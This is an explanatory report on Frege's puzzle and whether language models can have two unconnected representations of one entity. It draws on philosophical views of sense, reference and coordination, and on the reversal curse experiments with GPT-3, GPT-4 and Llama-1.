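# Frege cases in language models: whether a model can have two modes of presentation of one thing

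## Frege's puzzle, modes of presentation and how language models store facts

In a Frege case, a thinker has attitudes about one thing under two representations and fails to connect them. An ancient stargazer who watched one bright body in the evening and another in the morning, without knowing that both were Venus, was in a Frege case. The cases are named after Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), the German mathematician and philosopher who set out the puzzle behind them in his 1892 essay "Über Sinn und Bedeutung" ("On Sense and Reference"). Many philosophers explain Frege cases by saying that the thinker has two modes of presentation of one thing. A mode of presentation is the way a thinker perceives or thinks of the thing, so a thinker who has two of them can mistake one thing for two.

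Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes do something that looks similar, answering correctly about a person under one name or description and wrongly under another. The model might have two modes of presentation of that person. It might instead have two stored copies of a fact, only one of which the question retrieves, or it might fail to recall something. Telling these explanations apart takes some philosophy of language and some knowledge of how models work.

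### Hesperus and Phosphorus

Frege began with a question about sameness: is it a relation between objects, or between the names of objects? deRosset (2024), in *Frege*, a set of university teaching notes, lays out the argument in steps. "Hesperus" is a name for the bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" a name for the bright body in the morning sky. Both names pick out Venus. Now compare two sentences:

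- Hesperus is Hesperus.
- Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Anyone who understands "Hesperus is Hesperus" can see that it is true without looking at the sky, but astronomers had to discover that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. Frege's general point is that "a = a" is trivial, while "a = b" can be informative. Yet both names refer to Venus, so if identity is a relation between objects, both sentences about Hesperus express the same relation between Venus and itself. It is then hard to see how one could be trivial and the other a discovery.

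Frege rejected the view that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a claim about words, namely that the two names have one bearer. The view explains why the sentence can be informative, since it can take an investigation to learn that two names share a bearer, but it gets the subject matter wrong. People chose what to call the evening star, so the fact about the names is partly a fact about human culture, whereas Hesperus would have been Phosphorus even if there had never been any people. deRosset adds that the same puzzle arises without any mention of identity. "Hesperus is the same size as Phosphorus" can inform somebody, while "Hesperus is the same size as Hesperus" cannot, and nobody wants to conclude that claims about size are really claims about names.

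Frege's answer was that a name has a sense as well as a reference, and that the sense contains a mode of presentation. For example, if three lines a, b and c cross at one point, "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" refer to the same point but pick it out by different pairs of lines. Reference accounts for what a sentence is about and whether it is true, and sense accounts for what a person can learn from it. Frege added that if the signs "a" and "b" differed only in shape, and not in how they designate something, "a = b" would carry no more information than "a = a". Any two names in a language model differ at least in spelling, but by Frege's standard that alone does not give them different senses.

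Philosophers still disagree about whether the content of a thought includes a sense, or mode of presentation. Fregeans hold that it does, while Russellians hold that the content consists only of the things and properties the thought is about.

### The test for a difference of sense

The usual test is to swap one name in a sentence for a coreferring name (one that stands for the same thing) and check whether a person could rationally accept the original sentence and doubt the new one. Penco (2003) states this as a principle: two sentences express different thoughts if it is possible to understand both and coherently believe what one expresses without believing what the other expresses. The stargazer understands both "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and "Phosphorus is visible in the evening" but believes the first and doubts the second without making a mistake in reasoning, so the sentences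 differ in sense.

Speaks (2013), in *Individuating Fregean sense*, limits the test to an "ideal" subject, someone who understands both sentences and is rational and reflective. Speaks points out that a person with no German may well be unsure whether two German sentences agree in truth value, which shows nothing about what the sentences mean. A drunk, tired or distracted person may also hesitate over two sentences that plainly have the same sense. A model that answers wrongly when a thing is called by a second name may be closer to the tired person than to the stargazer, and the wrong answer alone cannot show which it resembles.

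A person can have two modes of presentation of one thing under a single name. Speaks discusses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of Peter, who hears the name "Paderewski" once for a pianist and once for a statesman. They were the same man, but Peter has no reason to think so, and he can wonder whether "Paderewski is Paderewski" is true. Paul, who never thought there were two Paderewskis, finds the same sentence trivial. To treat Peter and Paul differently, the test has to apply to particular uses of a sentence, not to the string of words.

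Speaks doubts that the test settles anything. When people apply it to their own use of "Hesperus is Phosphorus", they imagine someone considering that sentence before the discovery. But that person considers other utterances, in another place and time, so some relation has to link those utterances to the ones under test. If the relation can hold between sentences that differ in sense, the other person's doubts are no evidence about the original sentences, and with a few plausible further assumptions it follows that every sentence differs in sense from itself, which is absurd. If the relation instead guarantees sameness of sense, nobody can apply the test without already having an account of when two sentences have the same sense, which is half of what the test should have provided. Speaks concludes that the test, on any plausible reading, is compatible with the Russellian view.

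This objection has less force if the test is used only as evidence about how one thinker handles two names. Peter's doubts concern his own uses of "Paderewski", with no imagined substitute. A split in a model's answers would likewise be a fact about that model. Moving from that split to a claim about the content of the model's states would be a further step.

### Wide and narrow content

That further step involves the distinction between narrow and wide content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that an individual's intrinsic properties determine completely, so any exact duplicate of the individual must share it. Wide content depends partly on the individual's surroundings or history. The standard argument that ordinary content is wide comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a Twin Earth identical to Earth except that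 the liquid in its lakes and rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a man named Oscar would have used the word "water" to refer to H₂O, while his exact duplicate on Twin Earth would have used it to refer to XYZ.

Some philosophers used narrow content to explain Frege cases because wide content makes the people in them look irrational. Take someone who believes that Hesperus is a planet and that Phosphorus is not. In terms of wide content, this person believes that Venus both is and is not a planet, which is a contradiction. But the person could not discover the contradiction by reflection alone, and has made no mistake in reasoning. A natural proposal is that the two beliefs present the same object through different narrow contents, and that a person's rationality should be judged by narrow content.

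Narrow content could be several things. It could be a description that the thinker associates with a name, although the words in the description may themselves have wide content. It could be conceptual role, which is the causal role a representation plays in reasoning and decision-making. Ned Block, who set out that approach, left open whether conceptual role is a kind of content. Narrow content could also be a function that takes a thinker's context, including the history behind the thinker's concepts, and returns a wide content.

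In reply to this whole line of argument, Robert Stalnaker says that we can accept the need to describe the world as the thinker takes it to be and still deny that the description must be narrow. The ways people think of things may depend on their surroundings as much as the meanings of their words do. If Stalnaker is right, evidence that a model has two modes of presentation of Venus would not settle whether either is narrow.

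### How a language model stores a fact

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* how training sets the weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After many repetitions, a model given "To be or not to" assigns a high probability to "be".

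Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the formula behind this procedure. The probability of a whole text is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it, so the order of the words in a sentence affects what the model learns from it. Training on "Paris is the capital of France" makes "France" more probable after "Paris is the capital of", but nothing in the formula directly makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is". In the reversal curse, a model trained on a fact in one order fails to produce it when asked in the other order.

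A fact in a model's answer can come from the weights, as a lasting effect of training, or from the prompt, the text the model is currently reading. A model with nothing in its weights about an invented composer can still say where the composer lives if the prompt contains the address, but not once the prompt is removed. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of general text (pretraining), then usually train it further on a much smaller and more selective set (fine-tuning). Experimenters can also use fine-tuning to put an invented fact into the weights in one exact wording and then ask about it in another.

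A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates the list with information from other tokens in the text. For example, in Millière and Buckner's sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", information about "class" can reach the word "it". The same word can also have different representations in different contexts, as "play" does in Schüle's examples "the children play" and "theatrical play". By the middle layers, the activity at a person's name can carry much more than its spelling, such as the person's job or country. An entity representation is the pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about a particular person, place or thing.

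Whether a model has two modes of presentation of one thing depends on how its later layers use the two names. Different embeddings at the input are not enough, because two different names always start from different embeddings, or different sequences of them, even in a model that treats the names alike in every answer. Frege likewise thought that a difference in shape between two signs was insufficient.

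Researchers examine a model's layers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a feature from the model's internal activity. To find out whether a model registers the grammatical number of a subject, for instance, a researcher records the activity at some layer for many sentences, trains the probe to separate singular from plural, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is present but, as Millière and Buckner stress, not that the model uses it, because the information may have no effect on the output. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see how the output changes. In one such experiment, erasing the information about number made the model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

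The same limits apply to names. If a probe could read "planet" off the model's activity at both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", that would show that information about planets is available at both names. It would not show that the model uses that information when it answers, and still less that anything in the model connects the two patterns as being about one thing. Millière and Buckner add that even a pattern that passes tests for both presence and use may not be a genuine representation, since a genuine representation can be wrong about its object. Establishing that a pattern can be wrong in this way requires a theory of what it has the function of representing.

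### Whether names in a model refer

Two names can corefer only if each refers, and some researchers deny that the words in a model's output refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a clever octopus that picks up English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller think it doesn't know what "coconut" means, however well it imitates the way people use the word.

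Koch replies in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that reference requires much less than this. The argument starts from Kripke's account of names. In one example, Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Everything she now believes about Obama is false, but when she asks who he is, she is still asking about Obama. On Kripke's account, she can do so because she has joined a chain of use that began when someone gave a child a name and continued as each speaker passed it on to the next.

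Kripke held that to join such a chain, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. This condition seems to exclude language models, since Koch assumes that they have no mental states and hence no intentions. Koch answers that the intention serves to secure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name, and that a language model's design secures this continuity instead. Models take over names from human writers during pretraining, and developers build them to apply words as those writers did. Koch's claim covers semantic reference, which is what a name itself stands for, and leaves aside whether a model can mean someone in particular.

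Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts the conclusion but doubts the argument. Koch writes that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from, which Green finds hard to believe. A model builds its representations from the statistics of a corpus, which is not obviously how people learn words, and a model that works only on text cannot see a beach ball and describe it as red. Green starts instead from J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. A person who utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some grasp of its grammar but no idea of its meaning has still produced a sentence that means that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not have produced words. Because models are highly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their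 words carry ordinary linguistic meaning and their names refer to what they ordinarily refer to.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that training a language model creates no such chains. A message from a bank's computer can refer to a particular customer called Samuel because Samuel once filled in a form and the system carried his name forward. But the posts in a model's training data, Wheeler says, supply only data about sequences of words, as books by Kant and Ayer might for someone counting how often philosophers write "and". Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's output can be true or false because of the purpose its designers made it for. A thermostat's display, similarly, is true when it gives the right temperature, even though the thermostat has no intentions. Wheeler supports the account of training partly with ChatGPT's own explanation of how it works, which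 is weak evidence, but the point about word sequences does not depend on it.

On Wheeler's account, a name in a model works roughly like a bundle of descriptions, which is close to an older theory of names. Two names could then have different bundles but refer to the same thing. On Koch's account, the descriptions associated with a name don't determine what it refers to, but they could still differ between two names for the same thing. Neither account therefore rules out Frege cases.

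Other writers require even less than Koch does. Millière and Buckner report that Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that both a model's internal map of the world and its external causes can ground reference, and that for proper names the natural ground is a chain of communication. Koch, Green and Wheeler disagree about what would make "Hesperus" in a model's output refer to Venus, but all three allow that it can.

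These arguments concern the words a model outputs, but a Frege case also involves representations inside the thinker. We need a further assumption to say that the activity behind the word "Hesperus" is about Venus too. The rest of this report relies on two assumptions for the sake of argument: names in models refer to what they ordinarily refer to, and the internal representations that go with the names share their reference. Without them, there would be no single thing for a model to have two modes of presentation of. This reference is wide content, at least if it depends on the history of a name or the purposes of designers, so assuming it does not establish narrow content.

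### Four checks for a Frege case

When a model answers a question about something wrongly under a second name, the error can have many causes, and few of them resemble the stargazer's ignorance. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. **Do the two representations share a referent?** If they do not, keeping them apart is correct. Green mentions the name "Aristotle", which belongs to both an ancient philosopher and a modern shipping magnate. A model that attaches different facts to the two men is in no confusion.

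2. **Does the model have the fact under one of the representations?** A model that cannot answer under either name may simply lack the fact. The experimenter needs a correct answer under one name, and preferably under several wordings of the question, so that the success is more than the repetition of one memorised sentence.

3. **Does the model fail to use the fact under the other representation, though it succeeds when the facts are in the prompt?** Success with the prompt shows that the model can take the step from one name to the other when it has everything in front of it. A model that fails even then is in the position of Speaks's drunk or distracted subject, and its failure says little about modes of presentation.

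4. **Does learning the identity close the gap, as it does for a person?** Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus can at once apply to Phosphorus whatever she believed about Hesperus. If a model has learned the identity and still answers wrongly, ignorance of the identity was not what kept the facts apart, and a failure of recall or a second copy of the fact becomes the better explanation. It also matters where the identity is. A model may make the connection when the identity is in the prompt and miss it when the identity is only in the weights, and in that case the trouble may lie in retrieving the identity, with no second mode of presentation involved.

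## Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens: what Frege cases show about the content of thought

Fred wants to win the favour of his neighbour, Samuel Clemens. A friend persuades him that Clemens is vain, so Fred writes Clemens a flattering letter. In a second version of the case, the friend says instead that Mark Twain is vain. Fred believes this, but he knows Twain only as a famous author and doesn't know that "Mark Twain" is his neighbour's pen name. He still wants Clemens's favour, but he writes no letter.

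Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, use this pair of stories to ask what Frege cases show about the content of thought. A simple rule of everyday psychology seems to explain the letter: other things being equal, someone who wants a person's favour and believes that person is vain will flatter them. Because Twain is Clemens, Fred meets both conditions in the second story too, yet he flatters nobody, even though he isn't drunk, tired or busy. The stories differ only in how he thinks of the man when he forms the belief.

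Fregeans conclude that the rule should also require the desire and the belief to present the person under the same mode of presentation. Fred meets this condition when he hears about "Clemens" and fails it when he hears about "Twain", so he no longer breaks the rule. Any mode of presentation will do, as long as the desire and the belief share it. If Fred had wanted the favour of "Twain" and heard that "Twain" was vain, he would also have written.

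The Fregean argument assumes that the content of a belief must be fine-grained enough to explain what people do. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, illustrates this assumption with an absurdly coarse theory on which the content of a belief is just its truth value. Everyone has at least one true belief and one false one, so on this theory everyone believes everything, and beliefs can't explain why people act differently. Fregeans object that Russellian content is also too coarse, because it is the same whether Fred hears about "Clemens" or "Twain". Russellians must either treat Fred as an exception to the assumption or explain the difference in his behavior by something other than content.

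### Fodor's exceptions

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor kept the Russellian psychological laws and treated Frege cases as exceptions to them. These laws hold only other things being equal, so an exception need not refute them. The standard example is Oedipus, who wants not to marry his mother but marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. As Schneider explains in *Direct Reference, Psychological Explanation, and Frege Cases*, if only reference matters, then in trying to marry Jocasta he is also trying to marry his mother. He therefore seems to refute the law that people who want to avoid marrying their mothers will try to avoid it.

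Exceptions have to be hard to get, however. If any failure could count as one, the law about flattery would say only that people flatter those they want to please unless they don't. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, examine the argument Fodor gave for making an exception of Oedipus. It rests on a principle of "informational equilibrium", according to which people normally act as they would if they had all the relevant information. Fodor supported the principle with three premises:

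- You cannot choose one option over another unless you believe you would still prefer it if you knew all the facts.
- An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
- No psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational action as an accident.

Aydede and Robbins object that the principle is either too weak or in need of a better argument. If "normally" means "usually", the principle is plausible, but it doesn't make Oedipus an exception, because he knew who was who on almost every occasion. If the principle sets a standard that an agent must meet on each occasion, it excludes Oedipus when he marries Jocasta. But then it needs independent support, or he counts as an exception merely because he is in a Frege case. Aydede and Robbins deny that the premises provide that support. Rational people tend to justify their beliefs well, and well-justified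 beliefs tend to be true, which explains why rational action usually succeeds. Fregeans can accept this explanation as easily as Russellians. A Fregean psychology would also cover the failures and lucky successes of people in Frege cases, so it would explain more.

Heck objects that Frege cases are everywhere. Someone at an outdoor table in Harvard Square sees dozens of strangers pass and may already know several of them by name or through their writing. Heck once looked out of a window, saw a cat much like Joe, Heck's own indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe. Such recognition brings together two representations of one thing. If psychology could not explain people who have two separate representations of one thing, it could not explain how they ever recognise anything. Heck reports that Fodor later abandoned the reply.

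### One content, two symbols

Schneider also defends Russellian content, but she explains what goes wrong in a Frege case. Like Fodor, she supposes that thinking is computation over symbols in the head, often called a language of thought. Rupert (2008), in *Frege’s puzzle and Frege cases*, quotes her principle that a system will appear to act irrationally towards a thing if it has two symbols for that thing, has not linked them as coreferring, and needs the link to succeed. Fred's desire involves one symbol for Clemens and his belief involves another. Together, their contents would give him a reason to write, but the two states don't combine because the symbols don't match.

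Murat Aydede raised a difficulty for accounts of this kind. Rupert illustrates it with a crowd facing a villain while Clark Kent stands nearby. The people who don't know that Kent is Superman run away. They all behave alike, so one explanation should cover them all. Yet probably no two of them have the same symbol for Kent, because the connections between neurons and the associations of each symbol vary from person to person.

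Schneider answers that they need not share any symbols, because each needs only some pair of unlinked symbols for Kent. Rupert adds that in each person the sight of Kent activates a symbol connected with others that mean "mild-mannered" and "weak", and people who face a villain and think the man beside them is weak tend to run. The account is what Rupert calls "quasi-syntactic", because it appeals both to symbols and to the contents of the other states they are connected with.

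Rupert also tries to explain why the Fregean view seems so natural. People learn words largely by learning which inferences go with them, as when a parent tells a child that zebras have stripes. Children therefore come to expect that words supporting different inferences refer to different things. A child who has learned about brothers in one setting and uncles in another may need persuading that Uncle Henry is somebody's brother. Rupert thinks adults make a similar mistake when they take a difference in inferences for a difference in content. If he is right, the Fregean intuition is poor evidence for the Fregean view, though the view could still be true.

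Rupert accepts an awkward consequence of his view. Mary knows that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but has never heard that his real name was Samuel Clemens. Rupert's view implies that she still believes that Clemens wrote it. It also implies that when she later learns who Clemens was and says she never believed this before, she is wrong about her own past belief.

### Why the link cannot be one more belief

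Russellians can also explain the difference by appealing to Fred's other beliefs. In Heck's original story, Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is not much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset. A Russellian could adapt a proposal by David Braun and say that the grocer gave Fred a new belief, that his eccentric neighbour had died.

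Heck asks why Fred didn't believe that his neighbour had died as soon as he read the newspaper. On the Russellian view, he already believed that Clemens had died, and he had known all along that Clemens was his neighbour. The conclusion follows from these beliefs in one easy step, yet Fred might have had both firmly in mind without drawing it. So the proposal explains one Frege case with another. It doesn't help to say that Fred learned that the person named "Sam Clemens" had died, because he already knew that his neighbour had that name.

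Heck concludes that the grocer gives Fred a new belief with the same content as the one he got from the newspaper. The two beliefs differ in their relations to his other beliefs. Only the new one is "formally related" to his belief that Clemens is his neighbour, so only the new one lets him infer that his neighbour has died. Swapping whatever senses Fred attaches to "Twain" and "Clemens" would not change this explanation. Heck therefore rejects Fodor's reply but keeps Russellian content.

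Fregeans too may need something besides content. Christopher Peacocke holds that a few basic inferences fix a concept such as "or". Heck imagines a language with two symbols for "or", both governed by those same inferences. Someone could accept a sentence with one symbol without yet accepting the matching sentence with the other. The two beliefs would then be different but have the same Fregean content. To avoid this, a Fregean could say that every inference a belief supports is part of its content. But then Fred's beliefs about Clemens would have been different if he had not believed that Clemens once lived in Missouri, and we could no longer say that the same beliefs would have upset him even without that one.

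Almotahari and Gray call the relation that lets Fred combine two beliefs coordination. Two representations of an object are coordinated when the way they represent it directly encodes that it is the same object. Similarly, logicians repeat the letter "a" in "Fa" and "Ga" to show that both formulas are about one thing. Coordination cannot be a further belief that Clemens is Clemens. If Fred needed that belief as a premise, he would need another premise to connect the Clemens in it with the Clemens in his original beliefs, and so on without end. Almotahari and Gray define a Frege case as a situation in which someone has uncoordinated attitudes about the same object.

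### Mental files and relationism

Many philosophers picture coordination as a filing system. A mental file is a bundle of coordinated attitudes together with abilities to recognise the thing they are about. Almotahari and Gray describe an example in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*. Frederica lives next door to Stefani Germanotta and does not know that Stefani is the singer Lady Gaga. She has one file with Stefani's address and usual manner, which helps her recognise Stefani's voice on the phone. She has another file for what she knows about Gaga, whom she can recognise by her costumes and her singing. If Frederica hears on the radio that Gaga is unhappy, the news goes into the Gaga file and does not combine with her wish that Stefani be happy, because that wish is in the other file.

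Files are compatible with several views of content. François Recanati, for example, uses them in a theory of sense, while Almotahari and Gray use the word only as shorthand for a body of coordinated attitudes and the abilities that go with it.

Kit Fine's relationism makes coordination part of content without appealing to senses. Almotahari and Gray explain it as a small addition to the Russellian picture. The same object may occur in several of the Russellian propositions that a person believes or desires, and Fine adds a coordination scheme that groups some of these occurrences together. The scheme is an equivalence relation: each occurrence is coordinated with itself, coordination holds in both directions, and if *a* is coordinated with *b* and *b* with *c*, then *a* is coordinated with *c*. Fred's belief and desire each contain an occurrence of Clemens. The scheme coordinates these two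 occurrences when he hears about "Clemens" but not when he hears about "Twain".

Neither attitude on its own settles whether the occurrences are joined. In Fine's terms, the meaning of the attitudes may require that Fred's belief be about Clemens and that his desire be about Clemens, without requiring that they be about the same person.

### Whether Frege cases call for finer content

Fregeans, relationists and Russellians can all agree that Fred's two representations are uncoordinated. They disagree about whether coordination is part of content. Almotahari and Gray argue for the Russellian answer. Their first argument, in the 2020 paper, relies on Stephen Yablo's idea that a good explanation leaves out irrelevant detail. Suppose a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at a button when it lights up red. One day it lights up scarlet, and she pecks. A good explanation of why she pecks is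 that the light is red. The fact that it is scarlet is irrelevant, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

Almotahari and Gray think that the Fregean rule has the same fault as the rule about pennies. It may be true, but it includes a detail, the mode of presentation, that doesn't help explain the action. To test this, they ask whether Fred would still have written the letter if he had thought of Clemens in some other way. A Fregean will say that he might not have, because his belief might have changed while his desire stayed the same, and the two would then not have matched.

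Almotahari and Gray reply that in normal cases the two attitudes would have changed together. Two pennies struck one second apart at the same mint have the same design, and if one had had a different design, the other almost certainly would have too. Similarly, people think of a thing in the same way in two attitudes because they are sensitive to evidence that it is the same thing. If they were not, it would be a mystery why rational action so often succeeds. So if Fred had thought of Clemens differently, he would have done so in both attitudes and still written the letter. Almotahari and Gray accept that the friend might have tossed a coin to decide which name to use, and that a mismatch could then easily have happened, but they deny that such cases are normal.

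Almotahari and Gray's second argument compares Fred with an albino raven. Ravens are black, other things being equal, and albino ravens don't refute this, because they have abnormal genes. The claim that albino ravens are white is also true and explanatory, but that doesn't make albino ravens a species. Similarly, Almotahari and Gray accept that a lack of coordination correctly explains Fred's inaction, but this explanation mixes content with facts about how his mind carries that content. On their view, we can learn what content is only from explanations that show how an action made sense as a way of getting what the person wanted. Critics have read Fodor's reply as putting Fred beyond psychology. This argument does not, because it treats him as an exception to one rule who may follow many others normally.

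The raven comparison can also be used to answer Heck. On this view, Fred has the relevant content in an abnormal, uncoordinated way until the grocer speaks to him, and then has it in the normal way. That change explains why he is upset only then. The people in Harvard Square are not an objection, because "normal" here means working properly, not happening often.

Almotahari and Gray's argument depends heavily on letting only one kind of explanation determine content. They call their assumptions plausible but not mandatory. A philosopher who wants psychology to explain why Fred does nothing as much as why he writes could reject this restriction and, like Fine, keep coordination in content.

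Another argument for finer content doesn't need Frege cases. John Perry imagines looking in a mirror and seeing a bear about to attack a man. Perry doesn't realise that he is the man, so he shouts a warning when he should roll into a ball. A passing hiker who saw the scene would shout too, and the hiker is not in a Frege case. If thinking of a person as "I" is special, the evidence is the difference between Perry and the hiker, and it is irrelevant whether anyone has two unconnected representations of one person.

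### From finer content to narrow content

Even if the Fregeans are right that content is finer than reference, it doesn't follow that some of it is narrow. Reference doesn't distinguish Fred's beliefs, but reference is only one kind of wide content, and the beliefs might differ in another kind.

The terms "narrow" and "broad" make this easy to miss. Aydede and Robbins call a psychology "narrow" if it is not restricted to reference and truth conditions, and they allow such a psychology to describe a state by both its reference and its mode of presentation. Their definition concerns how fine the content is, not whether it is wholly internal. Schneider calls wide content "broad" only if its basic properties are reference and truth. In Schneider's terms, Frege cases threaten the view that all content is broad, but someone could give up that view and still hold that all content is wide.

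Many Fregeans hold views of this kind. For Gareth Evans, John Campbell and others, a sense is tied to a particular way of keeping track of an object, such as following it by sight or using its name. An exact duplicate of Fred on a distant planet might keep track of a different neighbour. If a sense depends on the object, the duplicate's sense differs from Fred's even though the two are internally identical, so the sense is wide as well as finer than reference.

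David Chalmers's "enriched intension" is an ordered pair of a primary intension and the actual referent. A primary intension is roughly a function that gives an expression's referent for each way the world could turn out to be. The primary intension may be narrow, but the pair is wide because it contains the referent. Almotahari and Gray note that Chalmers considers the pair the best single candidate for the explanatory role of content, partly because a primary intension alone doesn't determine reference.

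The duplicate also shows why narrow content appeals to people. Suppose the duplicate's planet has two men, a novelist known as "Mark Twain" and a neighbour called "Samuel Clemens". The duplicate hears that Twain is vain and writes to nobody. His two representations stand for different people, so he is not in a Frege case, but what happens inside him is exactly what happens inside Fred. People naturally want one explanation for both Fred and the duplicate, and it would have to appeal to something the two share.

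However, what the two men share need not be content. Each has two unlinked symbols, and that would be enough to keep the belief and the desire apart. Rupert identifies these symbols without regard to what they stand for, much as one can tell two words apart by their spelling. The difference between the symbols is internal, and so narrow in that sense, but it is not yet a difference in what either man takes the world to be like. A defender of narrow content could point to what Fred associates with the symbols, "novelist" with one and "neighbour" with the other. Rupert would reply that these associated symbols get their contents from causal relations to novelists and neighbours, so their contents are wide too.

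### A model with two unconnected representations of one person

Imagine a language model that helps people write letters and recommends flattery whenever it has learned that the recipient is vain. Its training text includes separate statements that Mark Twain is vain and that Samuel Clemens lives in Hartford, but none that they are the same man. A user asks how to win Clemens's favour, and the model suggests a plain letter. If the user mentions in the prompt that Clemens is vain, or that Clemens is Twain, the model suggests flattery. Suppose researchers also find two entity representations, one active when the model processes each name, and show by altering them that the model uses both. If the model has contentful states at all, the views would describe it as follows.

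| View | Description of the model |
|---|---|
| Fregean | The two representations differ in content, because they present Clemens in different ways. |
| Fodor in 1994 | They have the same content, and the plain letter is an exception to the rule about flattery. |
| Schneider and Rupert | They are two symbols with one content, and the model has not linked them. |
| Heck | States involving them can have the same content but lack the formal relation needed to combine them. |
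| Fine | They refer to one man, but the coordination scheme does not join his occurrences. |
| Almotahari and Gray | They have the same content, which the model carries in an uncoordinated and therefore abnormal way. |

The plain letter is consistent with every view, so it isn't evidence for one over another. Evidence for particular senses, rather than a mere lack of coordination, could come from a model that has the same facts under two names, equally well connected under each, but draws different conclusions depending on the name. Researchers would then have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as one name being much rarer in the training text.

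Almotahari and Gray's defence of Russellian content may also be harder to apply to a model than to Fred. They call his condition abnormal because human minds are normally sensitive to evidence that two attitudes concern one thing. We would need experiments to find out whether training gives a language model any such sensitivity. If training routinely left facts about one person unconnected, uncoordinated representations would be normal for the model, and the comparison with albino ravens would be much weaker.

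A model with only one representation of Clemens could also give the wrong answer, if it had stored the fact that he is vain twice and failed to retrieve one of the copies. Its answers would look like Fred's, but it would have no second representation of Clemens to coordinate with the first. Rupert thinks faulty memory and bad inference in people are probably breakdowns in lower-level mechanisms, and so call for neither a Fregean nor a Russellian solution.

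## Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son: the reversal curse

In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the effect of that name with this example, which has become the best-known candidate for a Frege case in a language model. "Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" refer to the same man, yet GPT-4 could connect him with his mother when the question gave his name, but not when it described him as her son. Similarly, Fred could use what he knew about his neighbour under one name only.

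### The invented celebrities

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences about Cruise were in GPT-4's training text, so Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented facts. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictional people, then paired them at random. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne became the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". For 30 of these people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, all in the same order. A third group of people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

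Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on these sentences, then tested them with new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, and the right description for a name 50.0% of the time when the name had come first. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word. When the test reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%.

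A score of zero could still hide some learning, since the right name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable answer. To check this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name *n*, given the description *d*, with the probability of a name *r* picked at random from the same training set. If the model had learned anything it could use in reverse, we would expect

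P(n | d) > P(r | d).

They made this comparison in twelve training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, used Llama-1 (a family of models from Meta), increased the training set to 40,000 documents and tried another fine-tuning method, but accuracy in the reverse direction stayed close to zero. The models could evidently reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, though. Given the fact there, with three worked examples of reversing a sentence, every version of GPT-3 scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one direction.

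### Real parents and children

For the test on real people, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for that person's child, and it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

These two percentages understate the difference. The 1,573 pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly, so on those pairs it scored 100% in the easier direction. The scoring in the harder direction was also generous. Because a parent may have several children, the experimenters asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. Of the individual answers, 28% named the celebrity.

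Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training text. They suspect the text mentions celebrities before their parents much more often than the reverse. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would make it less likely to answer questions about somebody's mother. But the Llama-1 models had no such training, and they too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

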